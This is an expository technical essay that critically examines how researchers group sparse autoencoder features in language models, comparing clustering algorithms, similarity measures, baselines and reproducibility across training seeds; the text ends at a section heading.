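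Some of the rest may still be valid clusters, because the search was for patterns that need at least two dimensions. A group of near-copies of one feature would fail that test but still be a good category. The count does show that being grouped by this clustering procedure is weak evidence that features have the kind of structure the team were looking for. A group of 1,000 features linked at 0.5 could be one large topic or a long chain through many topics, and we can't tell which from the clustering alone.

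Engels and colleagues also varied the threshold and the number of neighbours in the Mistral procedure. For each setting, they found the group that overlapped most with their original weekday group, measured by the Jaccard index of the two feature sets. The number of neighbours hardly mattered. Low thresholds merged all features into one group, high thresholds left every feature on its own, and the weekday group appeared in a range between them that the researchers call reasonably stable. This is good evidence that the weekday group doesn't depend on setting the threshold to exactly 0.5. But they tested only this group, which was chosen because it was already known to be interesting. Repeating the test for all 2,700 groups would have shown how many others persist over as wide a range of thresholds.

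The best evidence for the weekday group comes from an experiment that changed the model's position on the weekday circle. The team gave Mistral 7B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", which it answered correctly in 31 of 49 cases. At layer 8, they replaced the position for one day with that of another and measured how far the output moved from the original answer towards the answer for the substituted day. More negative scores mean a larger shift. A circle fitted directly to the activations scored −2.58, and one fitted within the plane found by clustering scored −2.01. At layer 6, the directly fitted circle had almost no effect (0.029), but the one from clustering scored −2.32, so in this case the chain led to something the model uses. GPT-2's weekday circle lacks this support because that model got only 8 of the 49 problems right, and guessing would get about 7.

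In the calendar patterns, unlike the flat week above, the strongest direction of variation usually reflects how intense the activation is. The circle lies in the second and third directions, so Engels and colleagues describe the overall shape as a cone. This suggests that the weekday vectors share a direction. If that direction accounted for half of each vector's squared length, neighbours would have a cosine of 0.81 and the farthest days 0.05. A threshold of 0.75 would then keep the week together and separate "blue" from "square". Whether single linkage can get both cases right therefore depends on how much the members of a real structure share besides their positions on the circle, which a researcher can measure.

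### Separate clusters can share a plane

Engels and colleagues give a geometric reason for trusting their groups. If all pairs of features with a cosine above a threshold T are in the same group, features in different groups have cosines below T. The spaces spanned by the groups should then be "approximately T-orthogonal by construction", meaning that no direction in one space has a cosine above T in absolute value with any direction in another. If this held, a low threshold would guarantee that each group describes its own part of the activation.

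A vector can be almost perpendicular to each member of a group and still have a much larger cosine with another direction in the space those members span. Suppose the unit vectors a₁ and a₂ belong to one group and have a cosine of 0.9, while b, a unit vector from another group, has cosines of 0.1 and −0.1 with them. The plane spanned by a₁ and a₂ contains their difference, a₁ − a₂, which has length √(2 − 2·0.9) = √0.2, or about 0.45. The dot product of this difference with b is 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2, so their cosine is 0.2/√0.2, or about 0.45, which is more than four times the largest cosine between b and either member.

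If the two members have a cosine of c with each other and b has cosines of t and −t with them, the overlap is

t·√(2/(1 − c))

and it grows as the members become more similar. With c = 0.9 and t just over 0.22, the overlap reaches 1. In that case b lies entirely inside the plane of a group that the threshold of 0.5 separates it from. The appendix to the paper does contain a valid bound of this kind, but its proof relies on the vectors within each group being nearly perpendicular too. Clustering by cosine selects for the opposite.

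Grouping rules can also separate related features. A rule that deletes links below a cosine of 0.5 also deletes links at −0.9, even though two vectors with that cosine lie almost on the same line. The Mistral procedure keeps only links to each feature's two nearest neighbours, so two features with a cosine of 0.6 can end up in different groups if each has two closer neighbours.

The remark is probably close to true for most pairs of groups. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has an overlap of about 0.02 with any given plane. The exceptions would be among related features, where the boundary of a group matters most. A researcher can check them by computing the overlap between the spaces, using only the decoder vectors.

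### Do other algorithms avoid the problem?

Complete linkage was designed to produce compact groups. It merges two groups only if all their members are similar enough to each other. Average linkage is a compromise that uses the mean similarity across all pairs from the two groups. The table shows the results for the two invented examples, using a threshold of 0.5 and merging equally strong links one at a time.

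| Method | Seven days on a circle | "Blue", "square" and "blue square" |
|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | one group of seven | one group of three |
| Complete linkage | three pairs and one day alone | one pair and one feature alone |
| Average linkage | three pairs and one day alone | one pair and one feature alone |

Complete and average linkage avoid the false cluster, but they also split the real one. Complete linkage can merge Monday with Tuesday, but it can't add Wednesday to that pair because Wednesday's cosine with Monday is −0.22. However it breaks ties, it ends with three pairs of days and one day left over.

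Any of the seven days can be the one left over, and a change of 0.001 in one cosine can decide which. Some versions of complete linkage avoid arbitrary choices by merging all tied pairs at once. If the days were perfectly evenly spaced, these versions would join all seven in the first step, but even the slightest unevenness would produce pairs again. Martínez-Pérez calls both complete and average linkage extremely unstable because small changes in the data can give very different results.

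We can use this instability by clustering many slightly disturbed copies of the data and combining the results. *Hierarchical Overlapping Clustering of Network Data Using Cut Metrics* (Gama, Segarra and Ribeiro, 2016) does this to derive groups that may overlap. Its motivating example is a dumbbell, two clouds of points joined by a thin bar. The clouds should be separate, but it's unclear whether the bar is its own group or its ends belong to the clouds. If we apply complete linkage to many noisy copies of the week, each pair of neighbouring days should be grouped together in 3/7 of the runs on average, or 43%, and days further apart should never be grouped. We can then see the circle of days in these frequencies, though not in any single run. Similarly, "blue square" would be grouped with "blue" in about half the runs and with "square" in the other half.

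HDBSCAN handles bridges by increasing the distances around points in sparse regions before applying single linkage. It keeps groups that persist over a wide range of thresholds. Two dense groups joined by a few isolated features can then stay separate, with the isolated features left out as noise.

In 2024, researchers ran HDBSCAN, a density-based clustering algorithm, on the decoder vectors of publicly available dictionaries, and it labeled most features as noise. In Gemma 2 2B, it left over 90% of features ungrouped in every layer. In GPT-2, it grouped about 35% of features in the best layer. The groups it formed were often easy to interpret. One contained 17 features for compass directions, and another contained seven or so features for days of the week and one for "yesterday". A third contained five features for different uses of the word "side". That group is correct if features are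 supposed to be grouped by word but false if they are supposed to be grouped by meaning, and density can't be used to determine which standard applies.

The high share of noise may be accurate. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) measured the cosine between each decoder vector and its nearest neighbour. In the language-model dictionaries, these cosines were much higher than for random vectors, but few were extremely high. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour above 0.97, and many of these were active on single digits or letters. Dictionaries for Inception-v1, an image model, had a larger share of very close neighbours. If most features of a language model have only moderately similar neighbours, a method that groups only features in dense regions will leave most of them out. A method that assigns every feature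 to a group has to rely on moderate similarities, where two features similar to a third are least likely to be similar to each other.

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no clustering method can have all three of these properties: scale invariance, richness and consistency. Scale invariance means that multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the groups unchanged. Richness means that for every possible partition, some set of distances produces it. Consistency means that the groups stay the same if we move members of the same group closer together and members of different groups further apart.

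Single linkage with a fixed distance threshold has richness and consistency but lacks scale invariance. Setting the threshold at half the largest distance in the data restores scale invariance but breaks consistency, as a worked example on the web page *Kleinberg’s Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* shows. Three or more points are all at distance 1 from one another, so the threshold is 0.5 and each point is its own cluster. If one of the distances is stretched to 2, the threshold rises to 1, every other pair counts as close, and all the points merge, although the only change was to move two points in separate clusters further apart.

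Scale invariance can matter for features even though cosines have a fixed scale. Leask and colleagues chose different thresholds for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, which amounts to adjusting the scale for each model. Anyone who makes this adjustment automatically, from the spread of cosines in a dictionary, risks the behaviour in the example. The theorem doesn't imply that groups of features are unreal, though. Martínez-Pérez points out that the impossibility disappears if the method receives further information, such as the number of groups.

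Gunnar Carlsson and Facundo Mémoli instead studied methods that produce the whole series of partitions, from the strictest threshold to the loosest. In *Persistent Clustering and a Theorem of J. Kleinberg* (2008), they proved that single linkage is the only such method that meets a few basic conditions. One is that two items on their own must merge when the threshold equals the distance between them. Another is that items in one group must stay together if we add more items or reduce any of the distances.

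Complete linkage breaks the second of those conditions. Suppose Monday and Tuesday have a cosine of 0.63, and Tuesday and Wednesday have 0.62. Complete linkage merges Monday with Tuesday first, and Wednesday can't join them. If we raise the cosine of Tuesday and Wednesday to 0.64, it merges those two first and separates Monday from Tuesday, even though the similarity between Monday and Tuesday hasn't changed.

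The conditions also make chaining unavoidable. On their own, "blue" and "blue square" merge at a cosine of 0.71, and the conditions require that adding "square" not separate them. By the same reasoning, "blue square" and "square" must stay together when we add "blue". So at 0.71 all three are in one group. Avoiding this means accepting that adding a feature to a dictionary can separate two others. That seems acceptable for interpretability, and sometimes desirable, since a larger dictionary may reveal that a feature in the middle was a combination of two unrelated things.

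Single linkage does have the advantage of stability. *Cotorsion torsion triples and the representation theory of filtered hierarchical clustering* (2019) summarises Carlsson and Mémoli's finding that its series of partitions is stable when the data change slightly, while those of complete and average linkage aren't. If no cosine between features changes by more than 0.01, the level at which any two features merge also changes by at most 0.01. A partition cut at one threshold doesn't have this stability. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the only link between two groups of 500 features has a cosine of 0.501. Lowering that cosine by 0.002 would separate all 250,000 pairs across the groups. Publishing the levels at which groups merge would let readers see such cases, which they can't do from a single partition.

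Carlsson and Mémoli returned to density in *Classifying Clustering Schemes* (2010), where they relaxed the conditions and found many other permissible methods, some of which avoid chaining. Those that can be built from a finite set of examples all change the distances and then apply single linkage. HDBSCAN's linkage step works the same way. Choosing an algorithm is then largely a matter of choosing a similarity measure, so which features belong together depends on what should count as similar.

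### Newer ways to group a dictionary

The recent paper *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* uses subspace clustering instead of links between pairs of decoder vectors, so it can group Monday and Thursday although they point in nearly opposite directions. This method would keep all seven days together, because their vectors lie in one plane. But the vectors for "blue", "square" and "blue square" also lie in one plane, and the method would group them just as readily. It then keeps only groups with an estimated dimension of at least three. That would remove the two-dimensional "blue square" group, but it would also remove vectors arranged in a perfectly flat circle. Vectors arranged in a cone would pass, because they span three dimensions.

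Bhalla and colleagues replaced decoder vectors with records of which features are active together. They took the three most relevant features for each of three concepts in Llama 3.1 8B (colours, days and temperature) and compared five measures of similarity on these nine features. Decoder cosine failed to separate the three concepts, as did the correlation between activation strengths. Two measures worked best. One was the probability that a feature is active given that another is, and the other came from an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each feature a value s of 1 when active and −1 when inactive, and fits the probability of a whole pattern of activity as

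p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. Each h accounts for how often one feature is active, and each J measures the direct link between two features after allowing for all the others. If two features tend to be active together only because both accompany a third, their J should be near zero. Strong negative values count as links too, since features for different days may belong together precisely because they are rarely active at the same time.

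This removes indirect similarity from the measure but doesn't by itself prevent chaining. In the case just described, each of the two outer features still has a strong direct link to the middle one, so grouping by connected components would still join all three. Features for unrelated kinds of text might also have negative links, because those texts seldom occur together.

The result for decoder cosine is compatible with Engels and colleagues' success with it, because the two studies tested different things. Bhalla and colleagues counted a measure as successful if all features for the same concept were similar to one another. A ring of weekday features would fail that test even if connected components recovered it perfectly, and three days picked from the ring may not be neighbours. The comparison also used only nine features, chosen in advance, so it provides little evidence of how the measures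 would perform on a full dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues did run the Ising method on a full dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, where it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still regard grouping after training as an unreliable workaround, because many features respond to more than one thing.

The evidence for a group has to come from outside the method that produced it. Kapp-Joswig and Keller (2022) warn in *Clustering* that judging a clustering by the criterion built into its own method can be circular. For example, complete linkage will always look good if we score groups by their least similar members. Engels and colleagues' intervention on the weekday circle avoids this problem because the clustering did not use Mistral's answers about the calendar.

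Such a test can confirm that features belong in a group without showing that the group is complete. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* selected 77 features of a Mistral 7B dictionary because they respond to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the model's representation of months accounted for only 28% of the 77 features' activation on those names. A group of 12 month features could therefore form a clean circle and pass every test above while leaving out most of the dictionary's activity on months.

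## Does closeness between learned vectors mean shared content?

Two features whose decoder vectors have a high cosine add nearly the same thing to the activation, but they can still be about different things, and features with a low cosine can be about the same thing. This is because the angle between two vectors also depends on how the model scales its activations and on how many features the dictionary has.

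### What changes a cosine besides content

Vectors that all lean towards one direction resemble one another, even if they are otherwise unrelated. If each vector has a cosine of m with a common direction and is otherwise random, the cosine between any two is about m². At m = 0.71, that is about 0.5, the threshold Engels and colleagues used for Mistral 7B. This shared lean is a case of anisotropy, an uneven spread of vectors over the possible directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Kawin Ethayarajh, 2019) reports an extreme example in the last layer of GPT-2, where the activations for two randomly chosen words had an average cosine close to 1.

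That result concerns activations. A sparse autoencoder adds a constant offset to every reconstruction, and the offset can account for a direction that all activations share, so the decoder vectors needn't contain it. But decoder vectors are anisotropic too, though more mildly. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reports how much the decoder vectors for Gemma 2 2B vary along each of their main directions. In layer 12, the variance was proportional to rank to the power −0.47, so the 100th direction has about a ninth of the variance of the first. In layers 0 and 24, the exponents were about half as large.

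A common direction can also create hubs, which are points that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Suppose most features have a cosine of 0.3 with the common direction and one has 0.7. Two unrelated features at 0.3 then have a cosine of about 0.09 with each other, but the feature at 0.7 has about 0.21 with each of them. It will rank high on many features' lists of neighbours without sharing their content. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović showed in *Hubs in Space* (2010) that hubs become more pronounced as the number of dimensions grows.

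Their data sets weren't SAE features, but something similar happens when researchers link SAE features by their activity. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom grouped features that are often active on the same token and found a few that are active on very many tokens. The features with the most links had decoder vectors close to the vectors that encode a token's position in the text. A position feature is active alongside almost any other feature, so we learn little about content from its links.

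Rescaling is a different kind of problem, because it can change every cosine without changing anything the model does. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked this out for simple recommender systems. Let X be a table of users and the items they chose. The model predicts the table as XABᵀ, where each row of B is the vector for one item. Now take any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal, and replace A with AD and B with BD⁻¹. The prediction stays the same, since

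(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = A D D⁻¹ Bᵀ = ABᵀ

but D⁻¹ stretches the item vectors along some axes and shrinks them along others. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first entry turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. If training penalises only the size of the product ABᵀ, nothing determines D, and the cosines are arbitrary. For a model with as many dimensions as items, one choice of D makes the cosine between every two different items 0. Penalising A and B separately does fix the cosines, but then they depend on the penalty.

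This objection doesn't apply to SAE features in exactly the same way, because doubling a decoder vector and halving the feature's strength leaves the vector's direction, and so its cosines, unchanged. But it can still apply to the activations the SAE is trained on. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones on unchanged. If we triple the weights going into such a neuron and divide the weights coming out of it by three, the model behaves as before, but its activations are three times as large along one axis. An SAE trained on these stretched activations would generally learn vectors with different cosines. The residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads and adds to, can't be rescaled as freely, because the model normalises it using all its entries together. Steck and colleagues didn't test SAEs, so this argument is inferred from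 the mechanism.

Choosing how to stretch the axes amounts to choosing an inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argued that the ordinary dot product has no special status in a language model. We can transform the final activations by any invertible matrix, and the output vectors of the words by a matching inverse, without changing any word's probability. They proposed choosing the inner product so that concepts which can vary freely of each other, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, are at right angles. Under their assumptions, one rule that does this is

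⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ y

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. This rule, the causal inner product, gives less weight to directions in which all words vary a lot. If the variance along the first axis is four times that along the second, the vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.6 but a causal one of 0. Park and colleagues tested the rule on LLaMA-2 with directions calculated from pairs of words, so it isn't established as the right measure for SAE features.

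Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms in Gemma 2 2B. If the model has a direction for "capital of", the step from Austria to Vienna should be parallel to the step from Switzerland to Bern. They found mostly noise among SAE features, so they turned to the model's activations in layer 0. There, the differences between words varied most along a direction that mainly tracked word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words, which distorted that parallelogram. The parallelograms became much clearer after they applied linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that separate known relations and suppresses those that vary within a relation. Some improvement was guaranteed because the method uses the relations as input. But the word-length effect doesn't depend on the method, and it shows that a property unrelated to meaning can dominate distances in a real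 language model.

### How a dictionary covers a curve

A low cosine similarity can mislead too, because several features for one concept can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues studied this for feature manifolds, which are curved or multi-dimensional structures such as a circle of weekdays. They first checked that Llama 3.1 8B uses such structures. In one test, they gave it sentences about Fahrenheit temperatures and averaged the layer 19 activations within each temperature range. When they moved an activation step by step from one average to the next, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot" changed smoothly.

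In their terms, a dictionary captures a manifold if one fixed set of at most k features can rebuild every point on it, where k is the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. A circle occupies two, although a single angle is enough to specify a position on it. They prove that a dictionary captures a manifold if k of its features span the manifold's space, the reconstruction is accurate, and every two vectors in the dictionary have an absolute cosine below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle the limit is 1/3. Any pair of features that researchers link at a threshold of 0.5 breaks this condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover the dictionaries in which those researchers find groups. The proof also assumes an idealised encoder that can give features negative strengths. A standard SAE can't, so two vectors can rebuild only points in the wedge of the plane between them, and a circle around the origin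 would need at least three.

The alternative is tiling, in which each feature covers only part of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms. In shattering, different parts of the manifold activate almost entirely different features. In dilution, the sets of active features overlap heavily, but no small set of features covers the whole manifold.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that tiling can require a great many features. Suppose a concept varies in d dimensions and at most k of its features, fewer than d, can be active at once. If ε is the permitted error as a fraction of the activation's length, the number of features must grow at least in proportion to

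(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

as ε shrinks. For a circle with one active feature at a time, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the number of features.

The cosine between neighbouring features also depends on how many features lie on a circle. By simple geometry, 16 evenly spaced features keep the error on the circle within about 20%, and neighbours have a cosine of 0.92. With 32 features, the error falls to about 10% and the cosine rises to 0.98. The language model is the same in both cases, and the cosine rises only because there are more features on the circle, so it doesn't measure how much content two neighbours share.

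Bhalla and colleagues tested which of these arrangements SAEs produce by building artificial data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. They trained dictionaries of 512 features and varied how many features could be active at once. The dictionaries captured the manifolds best when around four features could be active. With fewer, unrelated manifolds had to share features, and with many more, the dictionary used redundant features for each point.

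They then trained SAEs of five types on Llama 3.1 8B. For each concept, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving even when there were many more features than the manifold has dimensions, so these dictionaries dilute their manifolds. A complete group for such a concept would contain many partly redundant features, and no feature would represent the concept by itself.

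### Which measure finds the features for one concept?

Bhalla and colleagues plotted each of their five measures as a nine-by-nine heat map and looked for three separate blocks, one each for colours, days and temperature.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | the directions of the two vectors | no clear blocks |
| Correlation | the two features' strengths across inputs | no clear blocks |
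| Pointwise mutual information | how often both are active, relative to chance | not among the clearest |
| Conditional co-activation | how often one is active when the other is | clear blocks |
| Ising coupling | the direct link after allowing for all other features | clear blocks |

Decoder cosine can miss that features belong to the same manifold, under both capture and tiling. In capture, two features that span the plane of a circle may be at right angles, just like two unrelated features. In tiling, many features cover the circle, and those on opposite sides point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that belonging to a manifold depends on which features are active together, not on where their vectors point.

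That explains why cosine failed, but not why correlation did, since correlation also uses activity. Correlation probably failed because, as the temperature in a sentence rises, one feature along a curve weakens while its neighbour strengthens. Both may be active throughout, so conditional co-activation would be high, but their opposite movements lower the correlation.

The sign of an Ising coupling also indicates how the dictionary covers a manifold. Capture should produce positive couplings, shattering should produce negative ones because the features exclude one another, and dilution should produce a mixture. Conditional co-activation can't detect exclusion, because its lowest value is 0, which it gives to any two features that are never active together. It still separated the three concepts, so the three features for each concept are probably sometimes active together, as we would expect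 under dilution.

Exclusion is also hard to establish for rare features. Suppose two weekday features are each active on one token in a thousand. If they were independent, they would both be active on about one token in a million, and a sample of a million tokens would have a 37% chance of containing no such token. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that the features exclude each other. Detecting exclusion takes far more text, or text chosen because it mentions days.

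Bhalla and colleagues call recovering manifolds after training "possible but unreliable" because features that respond to several concepts, like "blue square", create links between groups. In their tests on artificial data, the manifolds were the same every time, but recovery depended on how many features the SAE allowed to be active at once. The couplings formed clean blocks when this limit was about 8 to 16. With a lower limit, features belonged to several manifolds and the blocks were faint. With a higher limit, single manifolds broke into fragments.

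### Do features that are active together lie together?

Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which features in a layer 12 dictionary of about 16,000 were active in each block of 256 tokens. They then grouped the features by shared activity, without using the decoder vectors. When they made two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

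They tried five measures of shared activity, and the phi coefficient gave groups that matched the geometry best. It is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no records:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁•m₀•m•₁m•₀)

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, m₀₀ the number in which neither is, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only one is. The terms under the root are the totals for each feature being active or inactive. Suppose two unrelated features are each active in 900 of 1,000 blocks and coincide in 810, as chance predicts. Their Jaccard index is 810/990, or 0.82, which suggests a strong link. Their phi coefficient is 0, because 810 × 10 equals 90 × 90. Phi corrects for the overlap that two features have merely because both are active most of the time.

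Li and colleagues compared these groups with the geometry in two ways. They clustered the same features by decoder cosine and measured how much one set of groups reveals about the other, corrected for chance agreement. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's activity group from its decoder vector and tested it on features it hadn't seen. The first result was 954 standard deviations above a baseline with shuffled cosine-cluster labels, and the second was 74 standard deviations above a baseline with random directions in place of the decoder vectors.

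These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure the strength of the relation. The number of standard deviations grows with sample size even if the relation stays just as weak. A correlation of 0.1 across 16,000 independent cases is more than 12 standard deviations from zero, although it accounts for only 1% of the variance. The agreement score and the classifier's accuracy are better measures of how much decoder geometry reveals about activity.

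Their result is compatible with the failure of decoder cosine in Bhalla and colleagues' comparison. When two or three groups cover a whole dictionary, each contains thousands of features. Decoder vectors can contain enough information to separate code from prose without showing which features belong to the circle of weekdays. Pairs of features with a higher cosine also tended to have a higher phi coefficient in both layers that Li and colleagues plotted, but the tendency was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12.

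### Small groups of co-active features

Clarke and colleagues looked for much smaller groups and counted activity on single tokens instead of blocks. They linked features by their Jaccard index in GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 features and in several Gemma 2 2B dictionaries. For each dictionary, they searched for a threshold that limited the largest connected component to 200 features. Most features were not linked to any other. As the dictionaries grew, the remaining groups became smaller and contained a smaller share of the features.

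Clarke and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries can replace features that activate together, such as "red" and "circle", with a single feature for both, as in the "blue square" example. But part of the trend may come from the procedure. A limit of 200 features is 26% of the smallest dictionary but only 0.4% of the largest, so the same rule can set very different thresholds for different dictionary sizes.

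The average pair of features must also coincide less often in a larger dictionary. The number of active features per token levelled off at around 30, so about 435 pairs coincide on each token. That is about one in 680 of the possible pairs in a dictionary of 768 features, but about one in 2.8 million in a dictionary of 49,152. Clarke and colleagues allowed for this by calculating how often each pair would coincide if its features were independent. Pairs that coincided much more often than that also became less common as dictionaries grew, which is better evidence for their explanation than the size of the groups.

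One of their groups, from layer 0 of GPT-2, has a feature for each day of the week and an eighth that is active on day names written without a space in front. On its own, the eighth looks like a second feature for Tuesday. Each of the other seven is active only on its own day, so only the eighth connects them. Deleting it would separate all seven days, just as deleting "blue square" separates "blue" from "square". The test for bridges would therefore reject this group, although its members belong together.

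Grouping features by co-activity also misses members that the decoder vectors reveal. A group for number words in Gemma 2 2B includes "two" to "ten" but not "one". To find out why, Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the activation direction that best separates number words from other tokens. The dictionary has a feature for "one", and its vector was closer to the probe's direction than any other feature's. But it was rarely active with the other number features, and Clarke and colleagues suspect feature absorption is the reason. A similar group for months in GPT-2 lacks May, whose feature is on its own.

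In other cases, features are active together because their meanings differ. GPT-2 has separate features for "how" in questions and for "how" as a matter of degree, as in "how difficult this is". Both tend to be active when the wording is ambiguous. Grouping them is reasonable if the group is meant to cover uses of "how", but a shared label such as "questions" would be wrong. Co-activity and decoder cosine miss different features, so a researcher can use each to look for group members the other missed.

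### Clusters on a two-dimensional map

Many people first encounter a dictionary as a map on which each dot is a feature. Anthropic's researchers drew such maps with a method called UMAP and noticed neighbourhoods of related features. Li and colleagues set out to test this impression quantitatively. UMAP links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, with stronger links to closer ones, then arranges the points in a plane so that linked points end up close together.

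Clusters on a two-dimensional map can be misleading. In a plane, at most three points can all be equally far from one another, but a 4,096-dimensional space can hold thousands of vectors at right angles, all equally far apart. A map of these vectors has to place some closer together than others, even though the original distances are all the same. UMAP also adjusts each point's distances to the spacing around it, so a feature whose nearest neighbour has a cosine of 0.2 is linked to that neighbour as strongly as if the cosine were 0.9. An isolated feature can therefore look like part of a tight group.

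Li and colleagues also published maps, made with a related method called t-SNE. They had already found their groups from activity, used the maps only to display those groups in colour, and ran both statistical tests on the full vectors. Their groups and test results therefore don't depend on the maps, whereas groups that someone outlines and names by looking at the clumps on a map do.

### What should we compare a group with?

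The easiest baseline is a set of random directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosines between them have a standard deviation of 1/64, so a threshold of 0.5 is 32 standard deviations above the mean. Among 65,536 random directions, which form 2.1 billion pairs, the highest cosine would be about 0.1. Every link at 0.5 in a real dictionary therefore exceeds this baseline, including the links in a false cluster.

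A stricter baseline keeps the overall shape of the data. The researcher calculates the mean and covariance of the real decoder vectors, draws the same number of random vectors from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance, scales them to length 1, and clusters them in the same way. These vectors have the same common direction and the same uneven spread as the real ones, but no finer structure. If they form similar groups, the groups reflect only the overall shape. With a mean of zero, the standard deviation of their cosines is roughly

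√(Σλᵢ²) / Σλᵢ

where the λᵢ are the variances along the main directions.

Li and colleagues fitted their exponent of −0.47 to the 100 largest variances. If it held for all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the uneven spread would raise the standard deviation from 0.021 to about 0.029. A cosine of 0.5 would still be about 17 standard deviations above the mean. So the uneven spread alone probably doesn't explain the links between features, and decoder vectors do form local clumps.

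Li and colleagues used a baseline of this kind, a Gaussian with the same covariance as the decoder vectors. They estimated the vectors' entropy, a measure of how spread out they are, from the distances between near neighbours, and subtracted it from the Gaussian's entropy, which is the highest possible for that covariance. A larger difference means more clustering. They found strong clustering, which the text places particularly in the middle layers, but the plot's caption describes the difference as smaller there. The printed formula for the Gaussian's entropy is also missing a factor of one half before the variance term, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

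A measurement in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* shows the need for a baseline most clearly. For each group of more than three features, the paper divides the number of features by the number of dimensions needed to account for 80% of the variance among their decoder vectors. A high ratio means many features share a few dimensions. The median ratio was 1.67 for connected components in Mistral 7B and 2.18 for spectral clusters in GPT-2. The paper takes these values as a sign that several features share a low-dimensional structure.

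The paper gives no random baseline for these ratios, but we can calculate a simple one from N vectors at right angles to one another, which share nothing. Once we subtract their mean, as principal component analysis normally does, their variance is spread equally over N − 1 dimensions. Covering 80% of it takes 0.8(N − 1) dimensions, rounded up, so the ratio is 1.33 for four vectors, 1.5 for six and 1.25 for ten. Adding the same vector to all of them doesn't change the ratio, because subtracting the mean removes it. Seven weekdays evenly spaced on a flat circle need two dimensions, a ratio of 3.5. The typical group in Mistral 7B is therefore only a little more compact than a set of unrelated vectors, and the typical group in GPT-2 is still far less compact than a circle.

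Even this comparison favours the groups, because the clustering selected features for being similar. A fairer one would take a random feature, add its nearest neighbours until the set is as large as a real group, and calculate the same ratio. If these sets were as compact as the real groups, clustering would have brought together vectors no closer than those found by picking nearest neighbours. A similar test for pairs would compare two features from the same group with two from different groups, where both pairs have the same cosine similarity, and check which pair is more alike in what activates it.

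EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tests written descriptions of features in a similar way. A description has to distinguish text that activates the feature from text that doesn't, and randomly chosen counterexamples make this too easy. EleutherAI therefore finds other features with nearby decoder vectors and checks whether the description distinguishes the original feature's contexts from theirs.

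## Do the same features and groups come back when the analysis is repeated?

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, and a number called the seed determines which ones. Training on the same activations with different seeds produces different dictionaries of features. If a group of features appears in only one dictionary, it depends at least partly on the starting weights. The group may be missing from the other dictionary because its features don't come back, or because they come back but fall into different groups. Studies that compare seeds have mostly measured whether the features come back.

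### Matching the features of two dictionaries

Feature 512 in one dictionary need not correspond to feature 512 in another, because the order of the features is arbitrary. Researchers therefore match features by similarity, usually the cosine between their decoder vectors.

The simplest rule matches each feature in the first dictionary to the feature in the second with the highest cosine, so several features can have the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. Suppose the first dictionary has two Monday features, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 to the only Monday feature in the second. The simplest rule matches both to that feature, while the Hungarian algorithm can match only one and gives the other a leftover partner that may be unrelated.

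The two rules rarely disagree this way in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, applied both rules to dictionaries for GPT-2. The sets of features matched by each rule had a Jaccard index of 0.978.

Both rules can give a feature a poor partner, so researchers count only matches that reach a threshold, usually a cosine of 0.7. As with links inside one dictionary, even a cosine of 0.5 would almost never arise by chance, so this threshold rejects some pairs that are almost certainly related. Matching at 0.7 also isn't transitive, so two features that match the same feature in a third dictionary may not match each other.

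Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked whether these cosines track what people would call the same feature. They matched features from two runs, then used language models to describe each feature and rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.28, pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.12, and pairs in the lowest range averaged 1.71. They rated only 20 pairs in each range, but similarity clearly rose with cosine. The rise was gradual, and these ratings don't show that two features become the same at 0.7.

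### How many features do two runs share?

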